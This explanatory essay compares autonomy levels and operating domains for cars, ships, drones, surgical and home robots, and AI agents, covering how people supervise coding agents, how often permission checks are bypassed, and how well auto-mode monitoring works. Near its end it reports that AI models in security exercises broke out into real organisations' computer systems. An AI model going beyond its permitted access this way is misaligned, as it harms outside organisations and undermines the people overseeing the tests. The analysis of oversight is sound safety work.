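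A ship may have to remain in a fallback state for hours, so the IMO code covers how it enters the state, stays there safely and recovers. The right state depends on where the ship is. If a ship loses propulsion two nautical miles from a rocky coast and drifts towards the rocks at one knot, the crew has two hours to arrange a tow, but in a narrow channel they might have a minute. Depending on the risk assessment, a ship may need several independent fallback states available at any time. The code's wording is not entirely consistent, because a later chapter also uses "fallback state" for a system that keeps operating at reduced performance, which sounds more like a degraded state.

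Every ship must have a human master with the means to intervene. Under the code, crew and remote operators should "always be able and prepared to take over" from the software, with "ample time" to understand the situation. Their role closely resembles that of the fallback-ready user in a Level 3 car, and the code, like J3016, doesn't specify how many seconds they should have. Most ships allow more time than cars do. At 12 knots, a ship covers about 370 metres a minute, which is a short distance in open sea but a long one in a port.

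The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is stricter than car regulators about how many machines one team may oversee. If a remote centre has approval to control one ship, adding a second may require a review of the assumptions behind that approval. No such review limited how many Waymo cars could request help at once during the San Francisco power cut.

### Drones: a boundary with some thickness

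In Europe, operators use a method called SORA (specific operations risk assessment) to apply for drone flights that are too risky to go ahead without authorisation but don't need full aircraft certification. The current version is in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), from the EU's aviation safety agency. It places three zones around a flight:

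1. The flight geography is the space where the drone flies normally.
2. The contingency volume surrounds it. A drone that enters this space must return to the flight geography or make a safe landing.
3. The ground risk buffer is a strip of land around the first two zones. A drone that escapes from the contingency volume should come down within it.

The first two zones together form the operational volume. When a drone leaves that volume, EASA classes the flight as out of control, even if every part of the drone is working. EASA also classes a flight as out of control whenever its outcome "highly relies on providence".

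The operator has to calculate how wide each zone should be. Suppose a drone flies at 15 metres a second and a height of 100 metres. If the pilot takes two seconds to react and the drone then brakes at 5 m/s², it travels about 53 metres beyond the flight geography, so the contingency volume must be at least that wide. EASA (2023) lists two methods for sizing the ground buffer. The simpler one makes the buffer as wide as the drone's height, and the other is based on how far the drone would travel sideways as it fell. Ignoring wind and air resistance, a fall from 100 metres takes 4.5 seconds, in which the drone moves 68 metres sideways. At 25 metres a second it would move 113 metres, so the 100-metre buffer given by the simpler method would be too narrow.

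A car's written domain usually has no such margin. Under the ISO draft, the car forecasts its exit from the domain early enough to respond, but nobody reserves a stretch of road for the response. The ground buffer also allows for a fallback that has failed. Cars have no equivalent, and people on a pavement can't be kept out of the area a faulty car might reach.

SORA scores the danger of a flight instead of assigning a level of autonomy, and it requires more proof for more dangerous flights. It aims for fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. Suppose that a falling drone would kill anyone within an area of 10 square metres. Over a suburb with 1,000 people outdoors per square kilometre, each crash would kill 0.01 people on average, so the operator could lose control at most once in 10,000 hours to meet the target. Over farmland with 10 people per square kilometre, the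 limit would be once in 100 hours.

The actual method uses classes instead of this sum. The drone's size and speed and the population density give a ground risk class, and the likelihood of meeting other aircraft gives an air risk class. The two classes together determine the flight's assurance level, of which there are six. At the lowest three, an authority may accept the designer's statement that the drone meets the design requirements. The fourth requires EASA to verify the design, and the top two require a type certificate, as for a crewed aircraft. A safeguard also gets only as much credit as its evidence supports, so an excellent parachute gets a low score if the operator has merely declared that it works.

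This is a useful addition to the car scheme, in which the domain determines what the maker has to prove but not how strong the proof must be. It also gives operators a reason to manipulate the boundary, and EASA tells them not to add airspace they don't intend to use just to change which areas count as neighbouring ground.

A drone's limits are easier to write down than a car's. According to *Operational volume, ground risk buffer and adjacent area*, from the UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, a British applicant submits the two flying zones as a shape on a digital map with a range of heights. The drone can compare its position with that shape at any moment. Weather and other aircraft are still as hard for a drone to judge as weather and traffic are for a car.

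### Surgical robots: levels without a domain

Medical robotics has borrowed the car scheme's automation levels. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, noted that J3016 had no medical counterpart and proposed six levels. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, searched US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records from 2015 to 2023 and sorted the 49 robots they found using a version of the scale that starts at Level 1.

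| Level | What the robot does | Robots found |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Follows the surgeon's movements | Not counted |
| 1 | Guides or assists while the surgeon keeps continuous control | 42 |
| 2 | Carries out a task that the surgeon starts, such as a row of stitches | 4 |
| 3 | Plans a procedure, which the surgeon selects or approves | 3 |
| 4 | Makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | 0 |
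| 5 | Performs a whole operation without a human | 0 |

Some of the 42 robots at Level 1 would probably be at Level 0 on the original scale, which puts remotely operated instruments there.

The medical levels don't match the car levels. A Level 4 car needs no supervisor, while a Level 4 surgical robot has one by definition. The medical scale mostly describes who makes the decisions, so it is closer to the 1978 scale for undersea vehicles.

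Even specialists apply the medical levels differently. Lee and colleagues put a robot that mills bone for knee and hip replacements at Level 3, because it plans the cut and the surgeon then supervises. *Surgery 4.0*, a 2026 paper, puts bone milling and laser eye surgery at Level 4, because the machine removes the tissue by itself once the surgeon has approved the plan or set the parameters. Under the 2017 definitions, Level 3 fits bone milling better, since the surgeon still makes the medical decision. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes a technical report on medical equipment that avoids the problem by rating four functions separately: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. A bone-milling robot could then score high for execution and low for selection.

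The levels are also a poor measure of danger. The other two Level 3 robots take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles for transplants. A mistake with a hair follicle matters much less than one with a hip, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that risk depends on the procedure. Yang and colleagues had already warned that Level 3 could mean very different things in an operating theatre and in a home, because medical robots, unlike cars, have an almost limitless range of tasks and settings.

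The levels also don't define a fallback. This matters less while a surgeon is watching, but a Level 5 robot would need a way to finish the operation or close up after a fault, because stopping while the patient has an open wound can cause harm. Such a robot would also raise a legal question, because the FDA regulates devices but leaves the practice of medicine to the profession. Yang and colleagues suggested that the FDA could certify the robot's design while medical bodies license it as they license surgeons.

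### Separate scores for task, surroundings and independence

In 2003 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began work with other agencies on Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), a framework that scores a robot separately on the complexity of its mission, the difficulty of its environment and its independence from humans. The independence score roughly corresponds to a J3016 level, and the environment score to an operational design domain. J3016 has no counterpart to the mission score because all the features it covers have the same mission, which is driving.

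For a robot that can do many jobs, the mission score is essential. A robot that can carry a tray across a ward without help is not necessarily fit to give out medicine there. But ALFUS requires many measurements, and someone has to decide how to weight them. Combining the three scores into one level also discards most of the information. On a scale of 0 to 10, a robot that repairs pumps in a closed workshop might score 8 for mission, 2 for environment and 5 for independence, while one that crosses rubble to take a photograph might score 2, 8 and 5. Both average 5, even though neither could do the other's job.

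ALFUS describes what a robot can do, so it is more useful for comparing robots than for deciding what a robot should be allowed to do. It doesn't specify what should happen when the robot reaches its limits.

### York's method for any autonomous system

Researchers at the University of York have developed a method, known as SACE, that does include those limits. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes how to use it to build a safety case for any autonomous system. To support the main claim, the developer must show both that the system is safe enough inside its operating context and that it remains safe enough outside it.

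The operating context has three parts. For a robot that delivers parcels around an office, they might be:

- Capabilities: the robot travels between desks by itself, but people load and unload it.
- Domain: corridors, doors, furniture and staff, during working hours.
- Scenarios: the robot and a person approach the same corner from opposite directions, for example.

The developer then looks for combinations of scenario, surroundings and decision that could cause harm, specifies how the robot must behave to prevent that harm, and checks the design against that specification.

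The right level of detail for the domain is hard to judge. An entry for "doors" may be too broad, because a robot's laser sensor may not detect a glass one, but a list of every material, colour and size would be too long to analyse. Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, recommend starting with broad entries such as "moving objects" and adding detail only when the safety analysis shows that it matters. In their example of moisture, it may not matter whether the source is rain or a spill, but a slippery floor or a blurred camera could be dangerous. They also define a reduced domain, in which a robot with a fault or in poor conditions continues under tighter restrictions, much like a ship in a degraded state.

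For the claim about safety outside the context, the developer considers four events: approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside and re-entering. The robot could recognise any of these too early, too late or by mistake. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a farm robot that may work in rain but not in snow. As the temperature falls, the rain turns to sleet, and the robot can't detect when it has left its domain.

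They also classify the machine's situation by whether it is inside its domain and whether it is acting autonomously. The main danger is a machine that is still acting autonomously outside its domain. According to their guidance, ending autonomous operation at that point "should be safe". This is reasonable if a person takes over in time or the machine is harmless when passive. It would be wrong for a drone in mid-air, so the developer has to examine that step for each machine.

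SACE sets out the right questions for a developer but relies on an existing definition of "sufficiently safe", which is the hardest threshold to set. It covers only the work done before a system enters service, and it deals with one system at a time.

### A specification for a robot that tidies a kitchen

General-purpose robots, including humanoids, are a harder test of the car scheme because their makers want them to do many tasks in places built for people. Suppose a company wants to sell a two-legged robot that tidies a kitchen while its owners are in another room. Its usage specification might look like this, with invented limits:

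| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Task | Move dishes to the dishwasher, put packaged food in one cupboard and wipe the table |
| Role | The robot does the whole task unsupervised and performs its own fallback |
| Rooms | The kitchen only, with the lights on and a dry, level floor |
| Objects | Unbroken dishes and sealed packets of up to 1 kg; no knives, medicines, hot pans or anything unrecognised |
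| Force | Grip of up to 20 newtons, about the weight of a two-litre bottle of water; hands no faster than 0.25 metres a second |
| People present | None within 1 metre; no children, visitors or pets in the room |
| Exit | Any condition above fails, or the robot can no longer check it |
| Request for help | A picture and a question to the owner's phone, with two minutes to answer |
| Safe state | Load put down, arms folded, robot seated on its dock, motors off |

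This resembles J3016's Level 4, because the robot can reach its safe state without anyone responding. It requests help only so that it can finish the job.

Suppose the robot is carrying a heavy bowl when a toddler walks in. It has left its domain, so it stops wiping and sorting, puts the bowl down, walks to the dock and sits. This might take 15 seconds, but the toddler could reach the robot in three. The robot therefore has to behave safely near a child even though its domain excludes children, just as a Level 3 car has to keep driving for ten seconds after it has asked a human to take over. Freezing at once would avoid walking into the child, but would leave the robot standing over them with the bowl.

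### Open-ended tasks and unlisted objects

J3016 leaves strategic decisions, such as the destination, to the user. This division is less clear when a user tells a robot to "tidy the kitchen". If the robot finds a letter on the table, it has to decide whether to leave it, file it or throw it away, and the answer depends on what the owner wants. The robot would be little help if it asked about every such object, but if it guessed, it would be setting some of its own goals. An AI agent told to "sort out my inbox" has the same difficulty.

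The specification avoids the problem by replacing "tidy" with three narrow chores. The University of York's *Closing the gaps* (2022) similarly covers machine learning only for specific tasks in well-defined contexts. It advises against giving safety-related work in open, changing settings to systems whose goals evolve. Such limits make the safety argument manageable but remove much of what makes a general-purpose robot attractive.

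Objects are a problem even for narrow chores, because a mug may be clean, full, hot or cracked, or may hold someone's contact lenses. Osborne and Hawkins's approach helps because the robot could detect every object but classify only the properties that affect safety, such as weight, heat and sharpness. It can weigh a mug as it lifts it and measure the temperature with an infrared sensor, but no sensor will show that the white powder in an unlabelled jar is drain cleaner.

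The safest rule is to leave anything unrecognised alone, but then the robot will often need help. Suppose it can handle 95% of the objects in a kitchen and each session involves 30 of them. If the difficult objects turn up independently, the chance of finishing without meeting one is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, so the robot would have to ask its owner for help in nearly four sessions out of five. If it could handle 99% of the objects, it would finish without help about 74% of the time.

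Some companies have their own staff take over tasks their robots can't do. In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid for homes. When NEO can't do a chore, its owner can arrange for a 1X employee to operate it remotely. This is equivalent to remote driving rather than remote assistance, so delays matter more. With a delay of 250 milliseconds, a hand moving at 0.25 metres a second travels about 6 centimetres before the operator sees what it has touched. The robot therefore needs its own limits on speed and force, even when a human is in control.

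### Bystanders in the home

SORA's safety target protects people who aren't involved in a drone flight, while participants should give informed consent to the risk. A film crew, for example, can sign a consent form, and the operator can keep the public out of the area below the drone.

A household can't easily be divided this way. The buyer may have read the specification, but a visiting grandmother, a cleaner and a two-year-old have not, and the child couldn't consent anyway. A remote operator adds a stranger who can see into the room. 1X lets owners mark areas as off limits and blur people in the video, but the owner makes these choices too. Hawkins and colleagues point out a similar gap for cars, where engineers decide which risks are acceptable while passengers and other road users bear them. The researchers want developers to document and communicate the basis for that decision, which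 would inform the buyer of a home robot but not the buyer's guests.

If the domain excluded visitors and children, the robot would still have to recognise them, and it would be unavailable in a family home for most of the day. A better specification would set force and speed limits on the assumption that anyone in the room might be an untrained child. The robot would be slower and weaker, but its safety would depend less on recognising faces.

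### When switching off is dangerous

Factory workers can usually make a robot arm safe by pressing an emergency stop that cuts the power, but a robot that balances on two legs would fall over. A robot modelled as a rigid, uniform pole 1.6 metres tall, leaning by five degrees when the power fails, would hit the floor about 1.2 seconds later with its head moving at about 25 km/h. A real robot's knees would probably fold and soften the impact, but a 30-kilogram machine could still seriously injure a child.

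A humanoid robot can fall if its motors lose power, so its fallback has to keep them running until the robot is sitting or lying down. Machine designers already distinguish a stop that cuts power at once from one that brings the machine to rest first, and a humanoid generally needs the second kind. But a controlled stop relies on the battery, computer and joints, any of which may have failed. Backup power and a second controller would cover some of these faults, as they do in a driverless car. A broken knee joint would need a different safeguard, such as falling away from people or having a light, padded body.

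Standards bodies have started to address this. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers legged or wheeled robots that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. In June 2026 it was still a committee draft. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, and it leaves out household robots. This scope is in effect an operational design domain that excludes places where a toddler is likely to be near the robot.

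Home robots fall under a different standard, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, whose second edition was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. It includes requirements based on physical contact between people and robots. The 2014 edition also extended protection to pets and property where appropriate (ISO, 2014). *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (IEEE Spectrum, 2026) reports technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee's criticism that the revision covers hazards, risk assessment and scenarios of use but sets no limits, proposes no test methods and has no means of enforcement. If Lee is right, the maker of the kitchen robot would have to choose the 20-newton limit itself and devise a test for it.

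In the slides *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather of the standards body ASTM says that existing standards overlook both dynamic stability and untrained users. A home humanoid involves both. Until a standard covers that combination, a maker could avoid the worst of the problem by mounting the robot's arms and cameras on a broad, heavy wheeled base. This robot can't climb stairs, but it stays upright when somebody cuts the power.

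## Proposals to give AI agents levels and domains

An AI agent that edits software or books travel shares the job with a person and works within limits, such as the tools and accounts it can use. Since 2023, researchers and companies have proposed levels to describe how the work is divided, domains to describe the limits, or both. Most are frameworks without test results. The existing measurements are mainly of the people who supervise agents, and they show that users approve nearly every action an agent asks to take.

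### A stated use for every assessment

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), an early proposal, borrowed the operational design domain but not the levels. Khlaaf argued that nobody can assess the safety of a general-purpose AI model in the abstract, because it has too many uses, each with its own risks. Khlaaf compared this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. A company that wants to use one language model in both a hospital and a bank would therefore have to assess it twice.

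The assessor describes each use under five headings:

- the field of application, such as health or finance;
- the people who build, use or are subject to the system, including what any human checker is there to do;
- the parts through which harm could arise, such as the training data or the interface;
- protected characteristics, such as age and disability, of the people it might harm;
- assets, such as data, money and computing power.

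The assessor then looks for hazards that arise from combinations of these, ranks each by probability times severity, adds safeguards and repeats the process. This is a lot of work. Khlaaf's 17 fields of application and nine roles for a human checker already make 153 pairs. Khlaaf also acknowledges that estimating the probabilities is an unsolved problem, because engineers design how a model learns but not what it learns.

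The five headings help an assessor find hazards, but they give a running system little to check. A car can compare its speed with a limit, but a chatbot has no comparable reading for "finance", and its user can move from recipes to drug doses in one sentence. Khlaaf's paper is a position paper that reports no tests, and it doesn't specify a fallback for use outside the domain. In June 2023 its publisher, the security company Trail of Bits (2023), put the same idea to a US government agency gathering views on AI accountability, arguing that auditors need verifiable claims about what a system is supposed to do.

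### Levels based on the user's role

In November 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a set of levels for general AI. They rated systems by performance and generality, and separately listed six levels of autonomy, from no AI to a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability would make the higher levels possible, but people could still choose a lower one. The scheme was mainly a way to discuss progress towards general AI, and did not set limits for a particular product.

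Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, based their scale entirely on the user's role. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers let it work without its user, and treat this as separate from the power its tools give it. An agent that can only use a calculator has little power, but it is highly autonomous if it runs all day unsupervised. Their main example is an agent with a web browser and programming tools, whose user asks about the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. Its designers could build it at any of five levels:

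1. Operator: the user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request.
2. Collaborator: they draw up a plan together and work in parallel, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time.
3. Consultant: the agent plans and does the work, but asks for the user's preferences and expertise. The user can request changes but not edit the work directly.
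4. Approver: the agent involves the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential.
5. Observer: the agent works alone. The user can read its activity log and press an emergency off switch.

Feng and colleagues don't refer to J3016, but their levels also describe roles that a designer intends. The level numbers on the two scales don't match, however. A Level 4 car never needs a human for safety, while a Level 4 agent on Feng's scale needs one to approve its riskiest actions.

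J3016 also specifies that the driver may stop watching the road at Level 3. An approver doesn't have to watch the agent either, so safety depends on the agent recognising which actions are consequential, which Feng and colleagues list as an open question. A Level 5 agent that meets an obstacle keeps trying other approaches until one works, whereas a car at the edge of its domain is supposed to stop. Feng and colleagues think the risks of Level 5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but that careful development could be justified in a closed environment, where mistakes can't affect the outside world.

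### Autonomy certificates

A level alone doesn't specify what an agent can reach, so Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. This closely resembles J3016's usage specification, which combines a level with a domain. The main difference is that an independent body would issue the certificate, whereas a carmaker assigns its own level. The issuer could be a government agency, a company or a non-profit such as METR, which tests AI models.

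The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent stays at or below the stated level. The issuer would then run its own private tests. Adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment would invalidate the certificate, though the issuer could approve small changes quickly.

Feng and colleagues sketch an "assisted evaluation" to determine an agent's level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and is Level 5 if it reaches the pass mark. Otherwise the tester repeats the tasks with more and more help. For example, if the pass mark is 80% and the agent scores 62% alone but 84% once someone grants approvals and supplies passwords, it is Level 4.

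They haven't run this test, and it is flawed because it measures how much help an agent needs, while the certificate is supposed to limit how far the agent acts without consulting anyone. An agent that never asks permission and fails many of its tasks would need a lot of help to pass, so it would receive a low level. An issuer would also have to record whether the agent stopped to ask when it should have.

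### Permission, capability and power

A company may have good reason to give a capable agent little freedom. Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil therefore use two scales in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026). One rates what an agent can do, from C1 to C5, and the other rates what it is allowed to do, from A1 to A5. The permission levels have nicknames similar to those for cars: "hands on", "instructions on", "eyes on", "mind on" and "mind off".

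The capability rating sets the highest possible permission level. Reviewers then ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable, considering the possible damage, whether anyone could undo it and who would answer for it. If the risk is too high, they consider lower levels, down to A1, where the agent acts only when a person calls on it. If even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system. An advanced coding agent could qualify for A4, where people set the goal and constraints but do not supervise each step.

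Zheng and colleagues argue that analogies with driving levels often merge capability and permission. This criticism is only partly fair to J3016, because legal limits don't lower a car's level under that standard. But the warning is useful for agents, because a company can easily mistake a good benchmark score for a reason to grant access. Zheng and colleagues applied their method to a data-engineering agent already in use at the company, and held it at a lower level than its capability would have allowed. This shows that a company can use the method, but not that the method prevents harm.

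Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, make a different separation. They keep the five user roles and add five levels of "agency", the power to act:

1. The agent works only with information that someone gives it.
2. It uses safe tools on its own system.
3. It reads outside sources but can't change them.
4. It makes changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts.
5. It makes changes that are costly to undo, such as payments or final submissions.

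Feng and colleagues let designers choose an agent's autonomy and power independently. Safin and Balta argue that a more powerful agent should have less autonomy, because an agent working alone has nobody to catch its mistakes. An agent that reads new legislation and posts summaries can run unattended, but one that files contracts needs a person to trigger or approve each filing.

Designers can add a checkpoint, where the agent always pauses, or an escalation rule, under which the agent pauses when it judges that it has reached its limits. They can also restrict its tools or have it save drafts for someone else to submit. Escalation is the closest of these to a car's request to intervene, and in both cases frequent or vague requests reduce the user's trust. Safin and Balta illustrate their approach with two public-sector examples. Their graph of workable combinations is a sketch and is not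 based on measurements.

A third framework from 2026 turns such distinctions into a risk score. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility, data sensitivity and the number of people a mistake could affect. A single 3 puts the agent in the top risk tier. This rule prevents averaging from hiding a serious danger, as it could in the ALFUS scores for robots, since an agent with eleven 1s and one 3 averages only about 1.2. The framework also uses the five user roles and counts any agent at Level 5 as high risk. The paper demonstrates the tool on an illustrative case.

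### Policy limits and rollback

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) borrows more directly from J3016. Goujon, an engineer at IBM France, describes how agents might run a large company's computer systems. The counterpart of the operational design domain is the range of situations that a company policy covers, and that of the minimal risk condition is a rollback, which restores the system to an earlier stable state.

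The model has five levels, from 0 to 4. At Level 3, agents carry out actions of low or moderate importance without constant supervision and refer anything outside their domain to staff. The company must have enough staff to handle those referrals, a condition Waymo's remote team failed to meet during the San Francisco power cut. At Level 4, agents also carry out highly important actions within a bounded domain.

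Suppose an agent wants to cut the price of a product:

1. A language model proposes the discount.
2. A separate, rule-based program compares the proposal with the company's signed policy, which sets a maximum discount.
3. If the proposal passes, another component issues a digital permit that expires in less than a second.
4. A checkpoint in front of the pricing system verifies the permit before the price changes.

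The policy forbids anything it doesn't cover, just as a restrictive list for cars forbids any condition it omits. The rule-based program also rejects the proposal if its background information is more than a minute old. The agent's rating of how well the proposal fits its goals can lower the maximum discount but never raise it, because an attacker who controlled the agent could make it report any rating.

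Carmakers generally rely on the automated driving system to detect when it leaves its domain. Goujon instead requires the evidence for each permission to come from a component other than the agent. This is an improvement, although the policy can still omit a danger that nobody foresaw.

Under this model, staff must be able to reverse any autonomous action within five minutes, and the agent must refer irreversible actions to a person. Where rollback works, it is more powerful than a car's safe stop, because it undoes what the agent has already done. It can also cause damage, since restoring yesterday's database erases orders placed since then. Goujon reports no empirical results and presents the performance figures as targets.

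### The parts of the scheme side by side

The table below combines these ideas. Its last column describes an example coding agent, with invented limits. The agent works in one repository (a folder of code with a complete record of past versions) and edits a branch (a separate line of versions that developers can later merge into the main one).

| Driving scheme | AI agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
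| Driving task | A defined job, with the goal left to the user | Fix one reported bug |
| Level | Who does the work and who handles problems | The agent works unsupervised; a developer reviews the result before merging it |
| Domain: tools | Actions the agent can take | Read and edit files, run tests |
| Domain: data | Information it can see | One repository, no customer records |
| Domain: accounts | Logins and permissions | A login that can change one branch |
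| Domain: spending | A budget | $20 of computing |
| Domain: time | A deadline | Two hours |
| Domain exit | The next step would break a limit, or the agent can't tell whether it would | The bug turns out to be in another repository |
| Request to intervene | A question, with the facts needed to answer it | A message to the developer, who has 30 minutes to reply |
| Minimal risk condition | Nothing is still running, and others can continue the work | Tests stopped, login cancelled, edits saved on the branch, main version unchanged |

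Most of an agent's limits are easier to measure than a car's. A computer can count exactly how many dollars an agent spends and how many minutes it runs, and a login either grants access or doesn't. But an agent's task is harder to define, because an instruction like "fix the bug" doesn't specify how much of the program the agent may rewrite.

### A coding agent at work

Suppose a developer asks the agent to find out why an online shop shows the wrong delivery dates. The agent creates a branch, reproduces the error and starts editing. After 40 minutes it traces the fault to a calendar program that several teams share and that is kept in another repository.

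This is a domain exit, and the agent's login doesn't give it permission to change the other repository. The agent could copy the calendar code into its own repository and correct the copy. This would stay within its limits, but the developer might not want to maintain two versions. So the agent sends a request that explains the fault and offers three options: work around it in the current repository, get permission to change the shared program, or stop. If the developer grants access to the second repository, the domain changes, and the agent would need a new certificate under Feng and colleagues' scheme.

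If nobody replies within 30 minutes, the agent stops its tests, saves its edits with a note and gives up its login, so the developer can continue the next morning. A fallback-ready user in a car has about ten seconds to respond, but the agent can wait longer because pausing its work won't cause a collision. It needs to keep some time and money in reserve. With a two-hour limit and five minutes of cleanup, the agent must send any request by the 85th minute to leave room for the 30-minute wait.

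Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, already has some of these parts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which software checks the agent's riskier actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. By default, the software treats only the current repository as trusted. Edits inside the project folder need no check, because the user can review them in the version history. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and hands control to the user, or the program ends if no user is available.

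Ending the program may not leave things in a safe state, because an edit may be half finished or a test server still running. Rolling back the files may not be enough either. If the shop's tests are connected to its live database, restoring the code won't bring back any orders the tests deleted. Zheng and colleagues give saving code to a repository as an example of a reversible action, but if the code contains a password and the repository is public, someone may copy the password before the developer removes it. Rollback is therefore enough only if the agent's domain excludes actions with lasting effects outside those files and the agent stays within that domain, which agents don't always do.

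This agent's level depends on the scale, so "a Level 4 agent" means little unless the speaker names the scale. By analogy with J3016, the agent is Level 4 because it can reach its safe state without help. It is also Level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, but because it needs a person's approval. On ExxonMobil's scale it falls between A3 and A4, since its edits are reversible but nobody supervises the individual steps. Safin and Balta would put its power to act at Level 4, or Level 5 if it could release the code to customers. It would probably be Level 3 in Goujon's model.

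### How often people step in

Most of these proposals rely on a person to answer the agent's requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, which at the time asked for approval before each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

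Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start.

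The interruptions also don't show that users catch dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32% of interruptions), and 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but none of the five main reasons Anthropic lists specifically concerns danger.

The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it stopped more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and sought approval or confirmation in 11%. In practice, these stops serve as requests to intervene, though Anthropic notes that they may not come at the right moments.

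In a wider sample of agents built on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic used Claude to make these classifications and found that it tended to overestimate human involvement. Claude judged only 0.8% of actions irreversible, or about 8,000 in a sample of nearly a million.

### Approval without reading

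Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because careful users would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Anthropic got better evidence from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, whom it recruited through a research company for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command.

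Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Unlike drivers in takeover studies, who had only seconds to respond, these testers faced no emergency, yet they still missed most of the commands. A permission request is nearly always a false alarm, so people get used to saying yes.

Auto mode, in which software does the checking, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943 and let 110 through. On this evidence, a human approver adds very little to the automatic check.

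The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic also published the results to support its decision to make auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers from 14 August 2026. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

People pay more attention to some of an agent's questions than to others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its requests to perform single actions. Some of those rejections probably reflect taste rather than safety, but the difference suggests that a designer will get more useful supervision from a few questions about the overall approach than from hundreds about individual commands. Users also need to know when the agent depends on them. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites a study by Shome and colleagues in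 which some people were wrong about when they had to take over, and some hesitated to give instructions because they didn't know how far the agent would go.

Many users also widen the agent's limits themselves. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that let it run certain commands without asking, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. About 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about system commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

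A carmaker decides whether its Level 3 feature can be used in snow, and the owner can't change that. The user of a coding agent, by contrast, can extend its domain with one click, usually to get rid of an annoying question and without reassessing the risk. Auto mode limits this by ignoring permission rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, but those rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

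## Whether a stated domain can contain an AI agent

A driverless car can do little besides drive. If it finds its road closed, it can turn round or stop, but it can't decide to reach its destination by other means. SAE International leaves the choice of destinations and waypoints to the user, and it discourages the word "autonomous" partly because even the most advanced driving systems are not self-governing. An AI agent also gets its goal from a user, but it plans its own steps toward that goal, which may include steps that nobody foresaw.

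The driving scheme relies on four assumptions that are riskier for agents: people can describe the domain in advance, someone can see when the system leaves it, the system's effects stay where it acts, and the system does not treat the boundary as an obstacle. All four failed to some degree in 2026, when AI models taking part in security exercises broke into real computer systems.

### Competence limits and enforced limits

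A domain can describe the conditions in which a system works well enough, or it can be a limit that something outside the system enforces. J3016 uses the term in the first sense. Level 3 and 4 features must also keep themselves inside their domain, but that relies on the same system that does the driving.

| | Competence limit | Enforced limit |
|---|---|---|
| Example for a vehicle | Dry motorways in daylight | Barriers along an airport shuttle's track |
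| Example for a coding agent | Bugs of a kind it usually fixes correctly | A login that can change only one branch |
| At the edge | The system can carry on, perhaps badly | The attempt fails |
| How to test it | Measure performance inside the limit | Try to get out |

An agent can be competent at far more than its enforced limits allow, and its login may also give it access to systems that it handles badly. A written instruction limits neither its competence nor its access. An agent told "Do not use the internet" can still use it unless something blocks the connection. Zheng and colleagues, who separate capability from permission, compare an agent to an employee who could do a task alone but has to ask first, which assumes that the agent will ask.

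### The incidents of 2026

Anthropic tests how well its Claude models can break into computers. In an exercise called capture the flag, a model gets a fictional scenario and has to find a piece of data hidden on a practice network. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident and published a detailed analysis.

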